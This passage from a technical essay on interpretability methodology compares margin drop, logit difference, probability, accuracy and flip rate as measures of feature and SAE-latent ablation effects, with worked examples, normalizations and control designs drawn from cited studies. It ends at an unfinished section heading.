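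Training on images of the rival that contain the same feature has the opposite effect, because it strengthens the feature's support for the rival. This could explain the low ratio for the airliner windows. The argument is rough because it leaves out AdamW's rescaling and changes in the features during training. To test it, a researcher could record the probabilities of the competing classes during training and compare each rival's share with the ratio measured by ablation.

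Class imbalance is another reason to doubt that the aircraft classifier reached the symmetric arrangement. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Imbalance Trouble* that this arrangement applies only when the classes are balanced. The Boeing 737 family has eight variants and therefore 800 photographs, while a family with a single variant has only 100.

The training may also have been too short. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 to 350 epochs, while Sharma's classifier came from epoch 12. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of neural collapse during the standard number of training steps on two image and two text datasets. It measured how tightly the activations cluster within each class, so it doesn't directly rule out symmetric weights.

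Related classes are especially likely to share features before collapse. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) found that image classifiers learn broad categories before narrow ones. A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on three broad groups of ImageNet classes in 6 epochs, but took 64 epochs to do so on random groups of the same sizes. Distances between classes in the network's features matched those in a dictionary-based hierarchy most closely midway through training, and less closely later.

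For aircraft, the broad category may be "large passenger plane". Maji and colleagues found that their 2013 baseline classifier confused Boeing and Airbus more than any other pair of manufacturers, perhaps because both make large airliners. A modern network makes far fewer mistakes, but its strongest competing class is still likely to be a similar aircraft. The average logit change across the other 69 families is a poor predictor of the change in that class's logit.

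### Limits of the aircraft results

The study covers one classifier, one dataset and one SAE, and another SAE might divide the same activations differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested how much this matters for two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in random seed. Li then removed a latent from one SAE and, separately, its closest match from another, and compared the effects on the encoder's output.

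The effects were similar for 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the setting. Li counted two effects as similar if they differed by at most half the size of the first. The experiment didn't measure class logits, so these percentages don't apply directly to the aircraft drops. But they mean that the landing gear latent's margin drop might not reappear with the best match from a second SAE, even if both latents seem to show landing gear.

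The eight latents are also weak evidence about the other 8,184. Sharma chose recognisable latents from those with the strongest activations, then tested them where they were most active. Weaker or less recognisable latents could have a different balance of class-specific and shared evidence.

Sharma reports no uncertainty intervals, and the 50 patches for a latent are not 50 independent examples. The DH-82 has only one variant in the dataset, so about 10 of its photographs are in the test set. But 49 of the top 50 patches for latent 3822 come from DH-82s, so many must come from the same photographs. Removing the latent everywhere gives exactly the same result for all patches from one photograph, so the average for 3822 is based on only about 11 distinct results.

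An interval calculated as if there were 50 independent results would be too narrow. Dahiya and Blondin deal with a similar problem in language-model prompts by resampling whole sentence templates, then the prompts within them. The equivalent for the aircraft drops would be to resample whole photographs and keep each one's patches together.

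## When do probability, accuracy and flip rate give a different answer?

Probability, accuracy and flip rate are computed from the same logits as the two drops, but drops of the same size can change them by different amounts. A margin drop of 0.1 may lower the correct class's probability by a few hundredths or by almost nothing. It makes a correct prediction wrong only if the margin was no more than 0.1 before the drop.

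### From margin to probability

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f_y) gives

p_y = 1 / (1 + Σ_{c≠y} exp(f_c − f_y))

The rival trails the correct class by the margin m, so its term in the sum is exactly e^(−m). No other competitor has a higher logit than the rival, so every other term is between zero and e^(−m). With K classes there are K − 1 terms, so the sum lies between e^(−m) and (K − 1)e^(−m), which gives the bounds quoted earlier:

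1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) ≤ p_y ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The probability equals the lower bound when all the competitors have the same logit, and approaches the upper bound when the rival's logit is far above the other competitors' logits. With two classes, the bounds are equal.

Because probability saturates, the same margin drop can lower it by very different amounts:

| Classes | Margin | Probability before | Probability after | Probability drop |
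| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70, all competitors tied | 10 → 9.887 | 0.9969 | 0.9965 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 1 → 0.887 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.023 |

The starting margins are only illustrative. The drop of 0.113 is the average Sharma measured when removing aircraft latents everywhere. Removing them lowered the correct class's probability by less than 0.001.

Saturation also gives uncertain images more weight in the average probability drop. Suppose a two-class classifier has a margin of 10 on 90 images and a margin of 1 on 10 others, and an ablation lowers every margin by 0.113. The 10 uncertain images then account for more than 99% of the average probability drop, but only 10% of the average margin drop.

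Solving the two bounds for m gives the range of margins that a probability allows:

log(p_y / (1 − p_y)) ≤ m ≤ log(p_y / (1 − p_y)) + log(K − 1)

With 70 classes, a true-class probability of 0.99 can correspond to any margin from 4.6 to 8.8. The prediction is always correct if the true-class probability is above 0.5 and always wrong if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Between those values, the prediction can be correct or wrong.

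The margin and the probability can move in opposite directions, because the margin compares the true-class logit only with the highest competing logit, while the probability depends on all the logits. Suppose the first class is correct and an ablation changes the logits from 8, 5, 5 and 5 to 8, 5.5, 0 and 0. The margin falls from 3 to 2.5, but the true-class probability rises from 0.870 to 0.924 because two of the three competing logits fall to 0.

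### What accuracy and flip rate count

Accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right. Let b be the share of inputs that an ablation changes from right to wrong, r the share it changes from wrong to right, and w the share it changes from one wrong class to another. Then

accuracy drop = b − r

flip rate = b + r + w

The flip rate is never smaller than the accuracy drop. If an ablation turns 10% of the predictions from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is at least 20%.

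Accuracy and flip rate don't change when a margin shrinks but stays above zero. If an ablation lowers every margin by 0.5, only the correct predictions that had a margin below 0.5 become wrong. The accuracy drop therefore depends on how many inputs had small margins, so the same feature can look important on a hard dataset and irrelevant on an easy one.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gives examples of accuracy at both extremes in GPT-2 small. The model got 0.0% of a set of addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It was right 99.5% of the time on a copying task, where the prompt repeats a list of four words and stops before the last one. An ablation with a large enough effect would lower that accuracy, but one with a smaller effect could leave it unchanged.

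Huang used the logarithm of the correct answer's probability instead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that log-probability also saturates, rising very little once the correct answer is the model's top guess. That wasn't a problem on the copying task, because the model was almost always right without being very confident. Its average log-probability was −0.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.44. Zeroing the five most influential heads one at a time lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.41, which cuts a typical probability by about a third.

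### How probability missed a harmful head

Probability cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. The lower limit explains why Zhang and Nanda (2023) identified only one of GPT-2 small's two harmful attention heads when they measured by probability.

Corrupting the prompts had already reduced the correct name's average probability to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Across all the heads, the average effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015. The threshold for flagging a harmful head was two standard deviations below the average, or −0.027, so a head was flagged only if restoring it pushed the probability below 0.003. The harmful head that was missed had an effect of −0.022, which did not reach the threshold even though it removed almost three-quarters of the remaining probability.

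The result depended on the type of corruption. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise instead of swapping names, the correct name kept an average probability of 0.13, and both heads crossed the threshold. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, its probability was 0.0005, and neither head crossed the threshold. Logit difference identified both heads under all three types of corruption.

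The same problem occurs in reverse when a researcher ablates a harmful head in a normal run. The correct answer's probability should rise, but if it is already 0.97, it can rise by only 0.03.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared metrics for how strongly a model prefers words for living things over words for objects. It chose a difference in average logits, partly because the probabilities were numerically compressed.

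### Damage to a few classes

Overall accuracy can also hide large damage confined to a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of place, then removed one unit (a channel) at a time. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

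Every class had the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. The loss on youth hostels contributes only 23/365, or about 0.06 points, to it. Some classes also improved slightly when Zhou and colleagues removed a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that such gains can offset the losses and leave overall accuracy unchanged.

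Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment in response to earlier work that had found class-selective units relatively unimportant. They confirmed that removing units that were more selective lowered overall accuracy less. But it lowered accuracy more for the worst-affected class, so overall accuracy and class accuracy supported opposite conclusions.

Average margin drop dilutes the damage in the same way as average accuracy, so the dilution isn't really a reason to prefer margins. If removing the bed unit lowered the margin by 3 on every bedroom image and changed nothing else, the average drop over the 365 classes would be about 0.008. Reporting results by class solves the problem for both measures. Picking out the worst of 365 classes does exaggerate the damage somewhat, since chance alone will make some classes look worse, but a fall of 23 points on 200 images is a net loss of 46 correct classifications.

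### Half the logit difference, few flips

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report a continuous and a discrete measure for the same patches. They gave GPT-2 small prompts of the John and Mary type and replaced part of its activations with values from a prompt that had the two names in the opposite order. A successful patch should make the model predict the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Their main measure is the fraction of the logit difference that the patch removes:

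fractional decrease = (LD_before − LD_after) / LD_before

At 100%, the two names have equal logits, and above 100%, the model prefers the wrong one. They also recorded how often the model predicted the wrong name:

| What they patched | Average fractional decrease | Predictions flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the neurons in layer 8's MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
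| A direction in the running total after layer 8, found from gradients | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| A direction in the running total after layer 8, found by training | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the direction in the MLP, a block of ordinary neurons, removed 46.7% of the logit difference but flipped only one prediction in 24. The logit difference averaged about 3.5 before patching, so a typical one would fall to about 1.9, which still leaves the correct name ahead.

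Makelov and colleagues prefer the continuous measure because several components often contribute to the same decision. A component that removes half of the logit difference rarely changes the answer alone, but three such components together would if their effects roughly add up. That assumption is more plausible for logits than for probabilities.

The average decrease can't replace a count of the flips. In the third row, it is above 100%, yet fewer than half of the predictions flipped. Decreases of 20% on one prompt and 220% on another average 120%, but only the second is large enough to flip the prediction.

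The paper is mainly about a further problem with the 46.7%. Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, which is odd because patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues argue that this direction combines two parts. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second would affect later layers but normally hardly varies. Patching along their sum uses the variation in the first part to activate the second.

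For example, their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The first number has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so all the information passes through the third. Patching the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, by replacing its value for an input of 1 with its value for an input of 5, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network gives for an input of 5, but the change comes through the second number, which normally carries no information.

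In GPT-2 small, removing the ignored part of the MLP direction reduced the fractional decrease from 46.7% to 13.5%, as this explanation predicts. A sensitive measure will detect such artificial effects along with real ones. Counting flips wouldn't reliably exclude them either, since the patch in the toy network completely changes the output.

### Which measure to trust when they disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare the common measures on four properties:

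| Measure | Continuous | Tracks confidence linearly | Compares Mary with John, whether or not a name is likely | Can mistake damage for recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct answer's logit | Yes | Usually | Yes | Maybe |
| Log-probability | Yes | Not near a probability of 1 | No | No |
| Probability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accuracy or rank | No | No | No | No |

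When the measures disagree, they trust logit difference most, mainly because components' contributions roughly add up in logits but not in probabilities.

The "Yes" in the fourth column for the correct answer's logit is doubtful, given the earlier example of a head that raises the logit of every name. Heimersheim and Nanda themselves warn that a single logit can be affected by components that contribute to many logits.

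Two papers from 2026 make recommendations of their own, and both base them on cases where the measures disagree.

### A smaller logit difference with the same accuracy

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested groups of attention heads in three language models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Xu replaced the heads' outputs with their averages and recorded logit difference and top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the correct token has the highest logit of all. In two cases, the logit difference shrank a lot while accuracy hardly changed:

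| Model and task | Logit difference | Top-1 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMoE, John and Mary prompts | 3.95 → 0.95 | 58.6% → 59.2% |
| OLMo, choosing a later year | 5.0 → 3.0 | 99.6% → 99.0% |

Each change in accuracy amounts to three prompts out of 500. Xu concludes that top-1 accuracy is the wrong primary metric for ablation studies and that researchers should report both measures.

The year task supports the recommendation. The prompt gives the year an event began and the century it ended, and any two-digit number that makes the end later than the beginning is correct. The logit difference is the average logit of the correct numbers minus the average logit of the numbers that are too low. The model was almost always right and the logit difference was large, so the heads could contribute 2 logits to it without being needed for the answer, and accuracy alone would have suggested that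 they do nothing.

The OLMoE result is harder to interpret. Before the ablation, the correct name was already ahead of the repeated name on 99.6% of the prompts, but top-1 accuracy was only 58.6%, because on about 41% of them some other token, such as a function word, outranked both names. On those prompts, the repeated name isn't the rival, so the logit difference may fall without the margin changing at all. With invented logits:

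| | Mary | "the" | John | Mary minus John | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before ablation | 16 | 15 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| After ablation | 16 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 1 |

The heads in question attend to the repeated name and seem to lower its logit, so removing them could well have an effect like this. In that case, accuracy and the logit difference disagree because they measure different things, not because accuracy fails to detect a loss of confidence in the model's next word. A margin over the whole vocabulary would agree with accuracy, and reporting it as well would show how much of the fall from 3.95 to 0.95 brought the model closer to a mistake.

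The measures agree when the effect is large enough. In a third model, Pythia 1B, Xu ablated two groups of heads together. The logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47 and top-1 accuracy from 90.4% to 37.6%. The model still gave the correct name on more than a third of the prompts, although the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

### A large fall in the correct token's logit

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, goes further and recommends the correct token's average logit as the primary indicator, with accuracy as corroboration and the loss as a conservative check. The main evidence comes from zeroing nine heads in Pythia 1B on 2,000 passages of ordinary text. Xu compared the effects with those of five random sets of nine heads:

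| | Before | After | Distance from the random sets, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 5.955 | 6.005 | 1.95 |
| Accuracy | 27.9% | 21.1% | −9.9 |
| Correct token's logit | 12.19 | 9.19 | −52.5 |

Xu's explanation is that the heads matter for finding the right token, but later layers make up for their loss well enough to keep the overall output nearly as good. A simpler explanation follows from the definition of the loss, which is minus the correct token's log-probability:

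loss = log Σ_k exp(f_k) − f_y

This also holds for averages. The correct token's logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term fell by 2.95. That term depends mostly on the highest logits, so the strongest competitors fell by nearly as much as the correct token. By shift invariance, any part of the fall that all the logits shared had no effect on the output. The average log-probability fell by only 0.05, although Xu describes the 3.00 as a fall in log-probability.

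The same subtraction works for the paper's other tests. In this table, a negative number means a rise:

| Model and text | Fall in correct token's logit | Fall in log Σ exp(f_k) | Fall in log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo, ordinary text | 4.88 | 3.44 | 1.44 |
| Pythia, ordinary text | 3.00 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| OLMo, artificial sequences | 1.57 | −0.28 | 1.85 |
| OLMoE, subset of ordinary text | 1.52 | 2.17 | −0.65 |
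| Pythia, artificial sequences | 0.64 | −2.05 | 2.69 |

The test with the smallest fall in the correct token's logit had the largest fall in its log-probability, because the competitors' logits rose. In OLMoE, the correct token's logit fell even though its log-probability rose. The correct token's logit is therefore a poor guide to how much worse the predictions became, although the rows don't give a strict ranking of the heads because they come from different models and texts.

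The figure of 52.5 standard deviations shows that these heads change the correct token's logit far more consistently than random heads do. Heads that mainly raise or lower all the logits together would do the same, so the figure isn't enough to support the claim.

The loss isn't reliable here either. Accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points, so the heads did affect which tokens the model chose. The average loss may not reflect this if the ablation makes some predictions worse and others better by similar amounts. This is plausible because the model was wrong on 72% of the passages before the ablation, and removing random heads lowered the loss by 0.24 on average. The fall in accuracy is therefore the best evidence in this test that the model's decisions depend on the nine heads.

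Heimersheim and Nanda's preference is better supported than Xu's recommendation. They call a single logit "somewhat unprincipled" because its baseline is arbitrary, though they find it tends to work in practice. A margin or a logit difference would have removed the shared part of the 3.00. Xu also presents the recommendation only as an observation that needs further study.

### When the decision itself is the question

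Accuracy and flip rate are the right measures of whether a classifier's decision depends on a feature. If a program uses only the predicted class, an ablation that reduces a margin from 10 to 5 doesn't change what the program does. Flip rate measures how often the decision changes, whether or not it was correct, and doesn't need labels. The accuracy drop measures the net effect on correctness.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploring a model and consider discrete ones a good fit for confirming a hypothesis. Continuous measures are better for exploration because a threshold divides credit poorly among features. Suppose a classifier has a margin of 3 and three features each contribute 1.2 to it. Removing one leaves a margin of 1.8, removing two leaves 0.6, and removing all three leaves −0.6, which flips the prediction. Whichever feature the researcher removes last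 appears to decide the outcome, and the other two appear to do nothing. The margin drop is 1.2 for each feature. But if the hypothesis is that the decision depends on the three features together, the flip is the expected result.

The two kinds of measure are also useful together. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) defines both a logit difference and a change rate, the share of trials in which the top token changes. The logit difference compares the model's original answer with the average of the nine alternatives. That average doesn't show how close the strongest alternative is, so the change rate adds information.

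A flip rate of zero for one feature shows only that removing that feature alone does not change the decision. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching in a component can flip a decision even when no single ablation does. This happens when several components each carry enough information to determine the answer.

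## How large must a drop be to count?

No fixed number of logits makes a drop large, because a drop of 2 could be most of one classifier's margin and a small fraction of another's. Judging a drop's size also requires knowing how large a drop removing a comparable feature would cause, and which inputs were averaged.

### Logits have no common unit

Multiplying all of a model's logits by 2 doubles both drops but leaves every prediction unchanged, because the order of the classes stays the same. For example, when the ablation changes the classifier's logits from 8, 5, 3 and 0 to 6.5, 5.5, 3 and 0, the true-class logit drop is 1.5 and the margin drop is 2. In the doubled model, the logits change from 16, 10, 6 and 0 to 13, 11, 6 and 0, so the drops are 3 and 4.

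Training can produce such differences in scale. Once a model classifies every training input correctly, scaling up all its logits lowers the loss further, because every term exp(f_c − f_y) shrinks. A model trained for longer can therefore have larger drops without relying more on any feature.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, show how the scale of the logits can mislead. They used the gradient of an image classifier's loss to search for small image changes that cause mistakes. This attack failed at first because the classifier was so confident that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant made the attack work much better, although it left the classifier's decisions unchanged.

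Doubling the logits does change the probabilities, raising class A's from 0.946 to 0.997 in the example. If the probabilities are the output that matters, the margin has a unit, because a margin of m means the odds of the correct class against its rival are e^m. A margin drop of 1 then divides these odds by about 2.7 in any model. But if only the decisions matter, raw drops from two models aren't comparable.

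### Four normalizations

Dividing the drop by a quantity that doubles when the logits double solves this problem. The table shows four such divisions for the ablation above, assuming that a corrupted input gives logits of 5, 8, 3 and 0, and that the difference between the output weight vectors for A and B has length 1.5.

| Measure | Before | After | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Margin ÷ baseline margin | 3/3 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.67 |
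| Position on the clean-to-corrupted scale | (3 + 3)/6 = 1 | (1 + 3)/6 = 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Margin ÷ gap between largest and third-largest logits | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/3.5 = 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Margin ÷ gradient norm | 3/1.5 = 2 | 1/1.5 = 0.67 | 1.33 |

Each of the four formulas gives the same value for the doubled model as for the original, but the values differ from one formula to another, so a normalized drop can't be interpreted without its formula.

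**Baseline margin.** The simplest normalization is Δm / m(x), the fraction of the original lead that the ablation removes. For a correctly classified input, a value above 1 means that the prediction changed. The true-class logit drop can also be divided by m(x), which here gives 1.5/3 = 0.5. Dividing that drop by the true-class logit doesn't work, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the result. Here it would be 1.5/8, or 19%, but adding 100 to every logit would make it 1.5/108, or 1.4%.

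Dividing the drop by the baseline margin is unreliable when that margin is near zero. A drop of 0.1 on a photograph with a margin of 0.01 scores 10. If 99 other photographs each score 0.1, that one photograph raises the average from 0.1 to about 0.2. On a misclassified input the margin is negative, so the fraction has the wrong sign. If the margin falls from −2 to −3, the fraction is 1/(−2) = −0.5, which looks like an improvement. Dividing the average drop by the average margin over correctly classified inputs is more stable, though it gives more weight to inputs with large margins.

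**Clean-to-corrupted scale.** The recovery formula that Zhang and Nanda use puts the corrupted run at 0 and the clean run at 1. For an ablation in the clean run, the corresponding fraction lost is

(LD_clean − LD_ablated) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

This makes the scale depend on the corruption as well as the model. The scale also becomes unreliable if the corruption hardly changes the logit difference. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* gives an example from GPT-2 small, using an error score that divides by the full model's change between the two inputs. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had an error of 0.267, but some larger circuits had errors up to about 80. Extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's change was close to zero, and on those prompts the undivided gap between circuit and model tended to be small.

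**Gap to the third-largest logit.** Croce and Hein's solution for their attacks was to divide the margin by a gap from the same run:

[f_y − max over c≠y of f_c] / (f_(1) − f_(3))

Here f_(1) and f_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For a correctly classified input, the ratio lies between 0 and 1. Attacks that used the ratio were up to 5% worse than attacks that used the plain margin, but up to 21% better on some models.

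This ratio is less suitable for ablations. With logits of 8, 5, 5 and 0, it is 3/3 = 1. If class A's logit falls from 8 to 5.1, A loses nearly all of its lead, but the ratio is 0.1/0.1, which is still 1. Because the denominator changes between runs, the ratio also does not change when an ablation shrinks every logit by the same factor. Keeping the denominator from the normal run would avoid both problems, but that denominator can still be close to zero if the top three classes nearly tie, and it cannot be calculated with only two classes because there is no third logit.

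**Gradient norm.** Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, wanted networks whose activations lie far from the decision boundary, where two classes tie. Computing the exact distance is intractable, so they approximate it by treating the logits as linear around the current activations h:

distance ≈ |f_y − f_b| / ‖∇_h f_y − ∇_h f_b‖

The denominator measures how fast the difference between the two logits can change as h changes. With a linear output layer it is the length of w_y − w_b, and the approximation is exact. Removing a feature with activation z and a direction d of length 1 then lowers the signed distance by

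z (w_y − w_b)·d / ‖w_y − w_b‖ = z cos θ

where θ is the angle between d and w_y − w_b. The normalized drop is the feature's size multiplied by its alignment with the direction that separates the two classes.

Dividing by a small gradient is again a danger. Elsayed and colleagues add a small number, such as 0.000001, to the denominator and cap the training loss. Distances at hidden layers also have arbitrary units. In a network with ReLUs, multiplying a layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the logits unchanged but makes distances at that layer 10 times as large. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) therefore normalizes the distances, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) does so using the variance of the layer's activations.

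Margin drop as a fraction of the baseline margin is the easiest measure to interpret when comparing how much two models' decisions depend on a feature, because in both models a value of 1 means that the true class ties with the highest-scoring other class. Reports that use this fraction need to state a minimum baseline margin and how many inputs fall below it.

### Dividing by the size of the removed feature

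A drop can also be large because the ablation removed a lot of activation. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, recommends dividing each effect by the length of the vector that the ablation subtracts. In the SAE studied, the median length was 3.60 for the least frequently active tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most frequently active tenth.

This choice reversed one result. Noël compared the rarest trained latents with equally rare ones from an SAE with random directions, measuring each latent's effect as the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after ablation. The typical effect of a trained latent was 0.68 times that of a random one without the division and 1.69 times with it, and both 95% intervals excluded 1.

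The undivided drop measures dependence more directly, because a classifier computes with a feature at its actual size. The divided drop measures how sensitive the output is to the feature's direction. The group with the larger undivided drop can have the smaller divided drop, so it makes sense to report both.

A large change to the activations needn't have a large effect on the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave Gemma-2-9B a prompt about the language spoken in Turkey. Zeroing one latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Zeroing another changed the activations only a quarter as much but raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

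### Controls

If the ablated run goes through an SAE, the first control is a run through the same SAE with no latent removed. Suppose the margin is 3.0 in the normal run, 2.6 after reconstruction, and 2.5 after reconstruction with one latent removed. Of the total drop of 0.5, removing the latent accounts for 0.1 and the SAE's reconstruction error accounts for the other 0.4.

That error can vary a lot between positions. For one Gemma-2-2B SAE, Noël found that the reconstruction had an explained variance of 0.86 without the special token at the start of each text. With that token included, it was −3.5, far worse than replacing every activation with the average. Subtracting the latent's contribution from the original activation keeps this error out of the ablation.

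The next control removes some other feature. Many studies pick an SAE latent at random, but most latents are inactive on any given input, and zeroing an inactive latent does nothing. Li counted the active latents in SAEs trained on two image encoders. On average, 76 of 3,072 latents were active at each position in one setting, and 223 and 552 of 6,144 in two others. A random latent in these SAEs is therefore active at a given position only 2.5% to 9% of the time.

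Suppose that removing any active latent lowers the margin by 0.1, and that each random latent is active on 2.5% of inputs. The average drop for random latents would then be 0.0025. The chosen latent would appear 40 times as important only because the researcher tested it on inputs where it was active. This may partly explain the near-zero drop for random latents in Sharma's aircraft study.

A better control is active on the same inputs and has a similar size. Several studies from 2026 match their controls in different ways:

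- *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) matches both how often latents are active and how strong they are when active. It studies 26 latents linked to a model's habit of correcting itself after its activations have been pushed off course. Ablating them greatly reduced the self-correction, while ablating three matched sets of 26 did not.
- Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compare each latent that responds to a single token with five controls of similar magnitude, at the same positions.
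- *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random latents to a control set until the vector it removes is about as long as the target set's. Matching the number of latents wouldn't guarantee this, because their directions can partly cancel.

In the study by Cho and colleagues, single-token latents produced larger logit drops than their controls even in the quarter of latents with the weakest activations, so activation size alone doesn't explain the difference. But the researchers measured each control only by its effect on the target latent's token. A control that supports a different token would show little effect on this measure, even if the model uses it heavily. Class logits have the same limitation, since a latent for propellers may affect the score for a Dash 8 but not the score for a Boeing 747.

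Closer matching also leaves fewer pairs to compare. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compares the accuracy scores of two groups of latents that differ in how often they are active. Limiting pairs to latents within 5 percentile points of each other in activity removed nearly all of that difference but kept only 55% of the possible pairs. A 20-point limit kept 86% but removed less of the difference. The gap in accuracy was 1.6 percentage points without matching and between 2.0 and 2.5 with it, so activity didn't explain the gap, though matched latents can still differ in what they respond to.

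### A comparison with 100 random circuits

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia language models for circuits, the sets of connections that the models use to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. For example, if a prompt contains A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C again, the right answer is D. They found 75 circuits and compared each with 100 random controls, which were sets of the same number of connections. To test a set, they kept its connections intact and replaced the values on all the others with values from a corrupted prompt.

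Each of the 75 circuits outperformed all 100 of its random sets. If a circuit were just another random set, it would have about a 1% chance of ranking first among the 101. Using more random sets would lower that chance, but it wouldn't make the comparison fairer.

The main weakness is that the random connections may not join up. In the largest model, the circuits kept an average of 2.8% of all connections. A random set of that size contains any particular chain of three connections about once in 46,000 draws. There are many possible chains, but most random sets probably carry little useful information from the prompt to the output. Beating them shows only that the search found something relevant to the task.

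In a harder test from the same study, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a core of connections that the search had selected for both rare and common words, and that already partly worked. Adding connections selected for only one frequency range raised accuracy by about 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1% to 3%. This small gain is more informative than in the earlier test because the random connections had a working circuit to join.

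### Which inputs go into the average

An average drop over a latent's strongest inputs, like Sharma's, can be much larger than the average over all inputs, so the two are not interchangeable. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of images and removing it lowers the margin by 0.2 on each of them. The average drop is then 0.2 over the 50 strongest examples but 0.002 over all images.

Choosing the strongest position also makes the result depend on the SAE, because the SAE's activations determine that position. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, each with one difference in training, so each latent began as the same direction in all six. For Gemma-2-2B, a latent's maximum fell on the same token in two of these SAEs only 13.9% of the time. Choosing at random among the tokens where the latent was active would have given 3.5%.

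Noël then split the variance in measured effects by source. When each SAE was measured at its own preferred tokens, differences between SAEs on individual latents made up 7.6% of the variance for Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% for Gemma-3-1B. When all six were measured at shared tokens, these shares fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. A different rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B, so the size of the reduction depends partly on that rule.

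The choice of token mattered more than the choice of SAE. Differences between positions for the same latent accounted for 67.4% of the variance, and neither the latent's strength nor the token's place in the text explained much of it. The effects were measured as KL divergences, not margin drops, and both models come from one family. But a drop measured at one token per latent could easily depend just as much on which token was chosen, so Noël recommends reporting the position and the number of positions tested.

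### Rare, large effects

It might seem safe to estimate a latent's average effect by multiplying its average activation by the output's average sensitivity to it. Guo and colleagues show what this leaves out. Let z be the latent's activation and g the rate at which the output rises as the latent's contribution grows. For small changes, zeroing the latent lowers the output by zg. If the latent acts at one position, the average drop is

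E[zg] = E[z] E[g] + cov(z, g)

where E is the average over inputs. With several positions, one adds up these terms. The covariance is positive if the output tends to be more sensitive to the latent on inputs where it is more active.

Suppose a latent has z = 10 on one input in 100 and is inactive on the rest. Let g be 0.5 where the latent is active and 0.01 elsewhere:

- The average activation is 0.1 and the average sensitivity is 0.0149, so their product is 0.0015.
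- The actual average drop is 10 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.05.
- The covariance supplies the remaining 0.0485, or 97% of the drop.

If g is −0.5 on the one active input instead, the average drop is −0.05, but the product of the averages is still slightly positive, so the estimate has the wrong sign.

Dividing the covariance by the product of the means shows why rare latents are prone to this:

cov(z, g) / (E[z] E[g]) = ρ × (σ_z / E[z]) × (σ_g / E[g])

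Here ρ is the correlation between z and g, and σ is a standard deviation. For a latent that is active on a fraction p of inputs, always at the same strength, σ_z / E[z] equals √((1 − p)/p). This is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01.

Guo and colleagues found that the covariance was larger than the product of means for a substantial share of the latents they selected in four language models. Computing zg separately for each prompt avoids this problem. The per-prompt values predicted the right sign for 91% to 97% of the ablations that changed the output, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe did worse partly because it used only the last position, while many latents were active elsewhere. The per-prompt calculation is still a linear approximation, so it is better for choosing which latents to ablate than for replacing the ablation.

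### Paired differences and intervals

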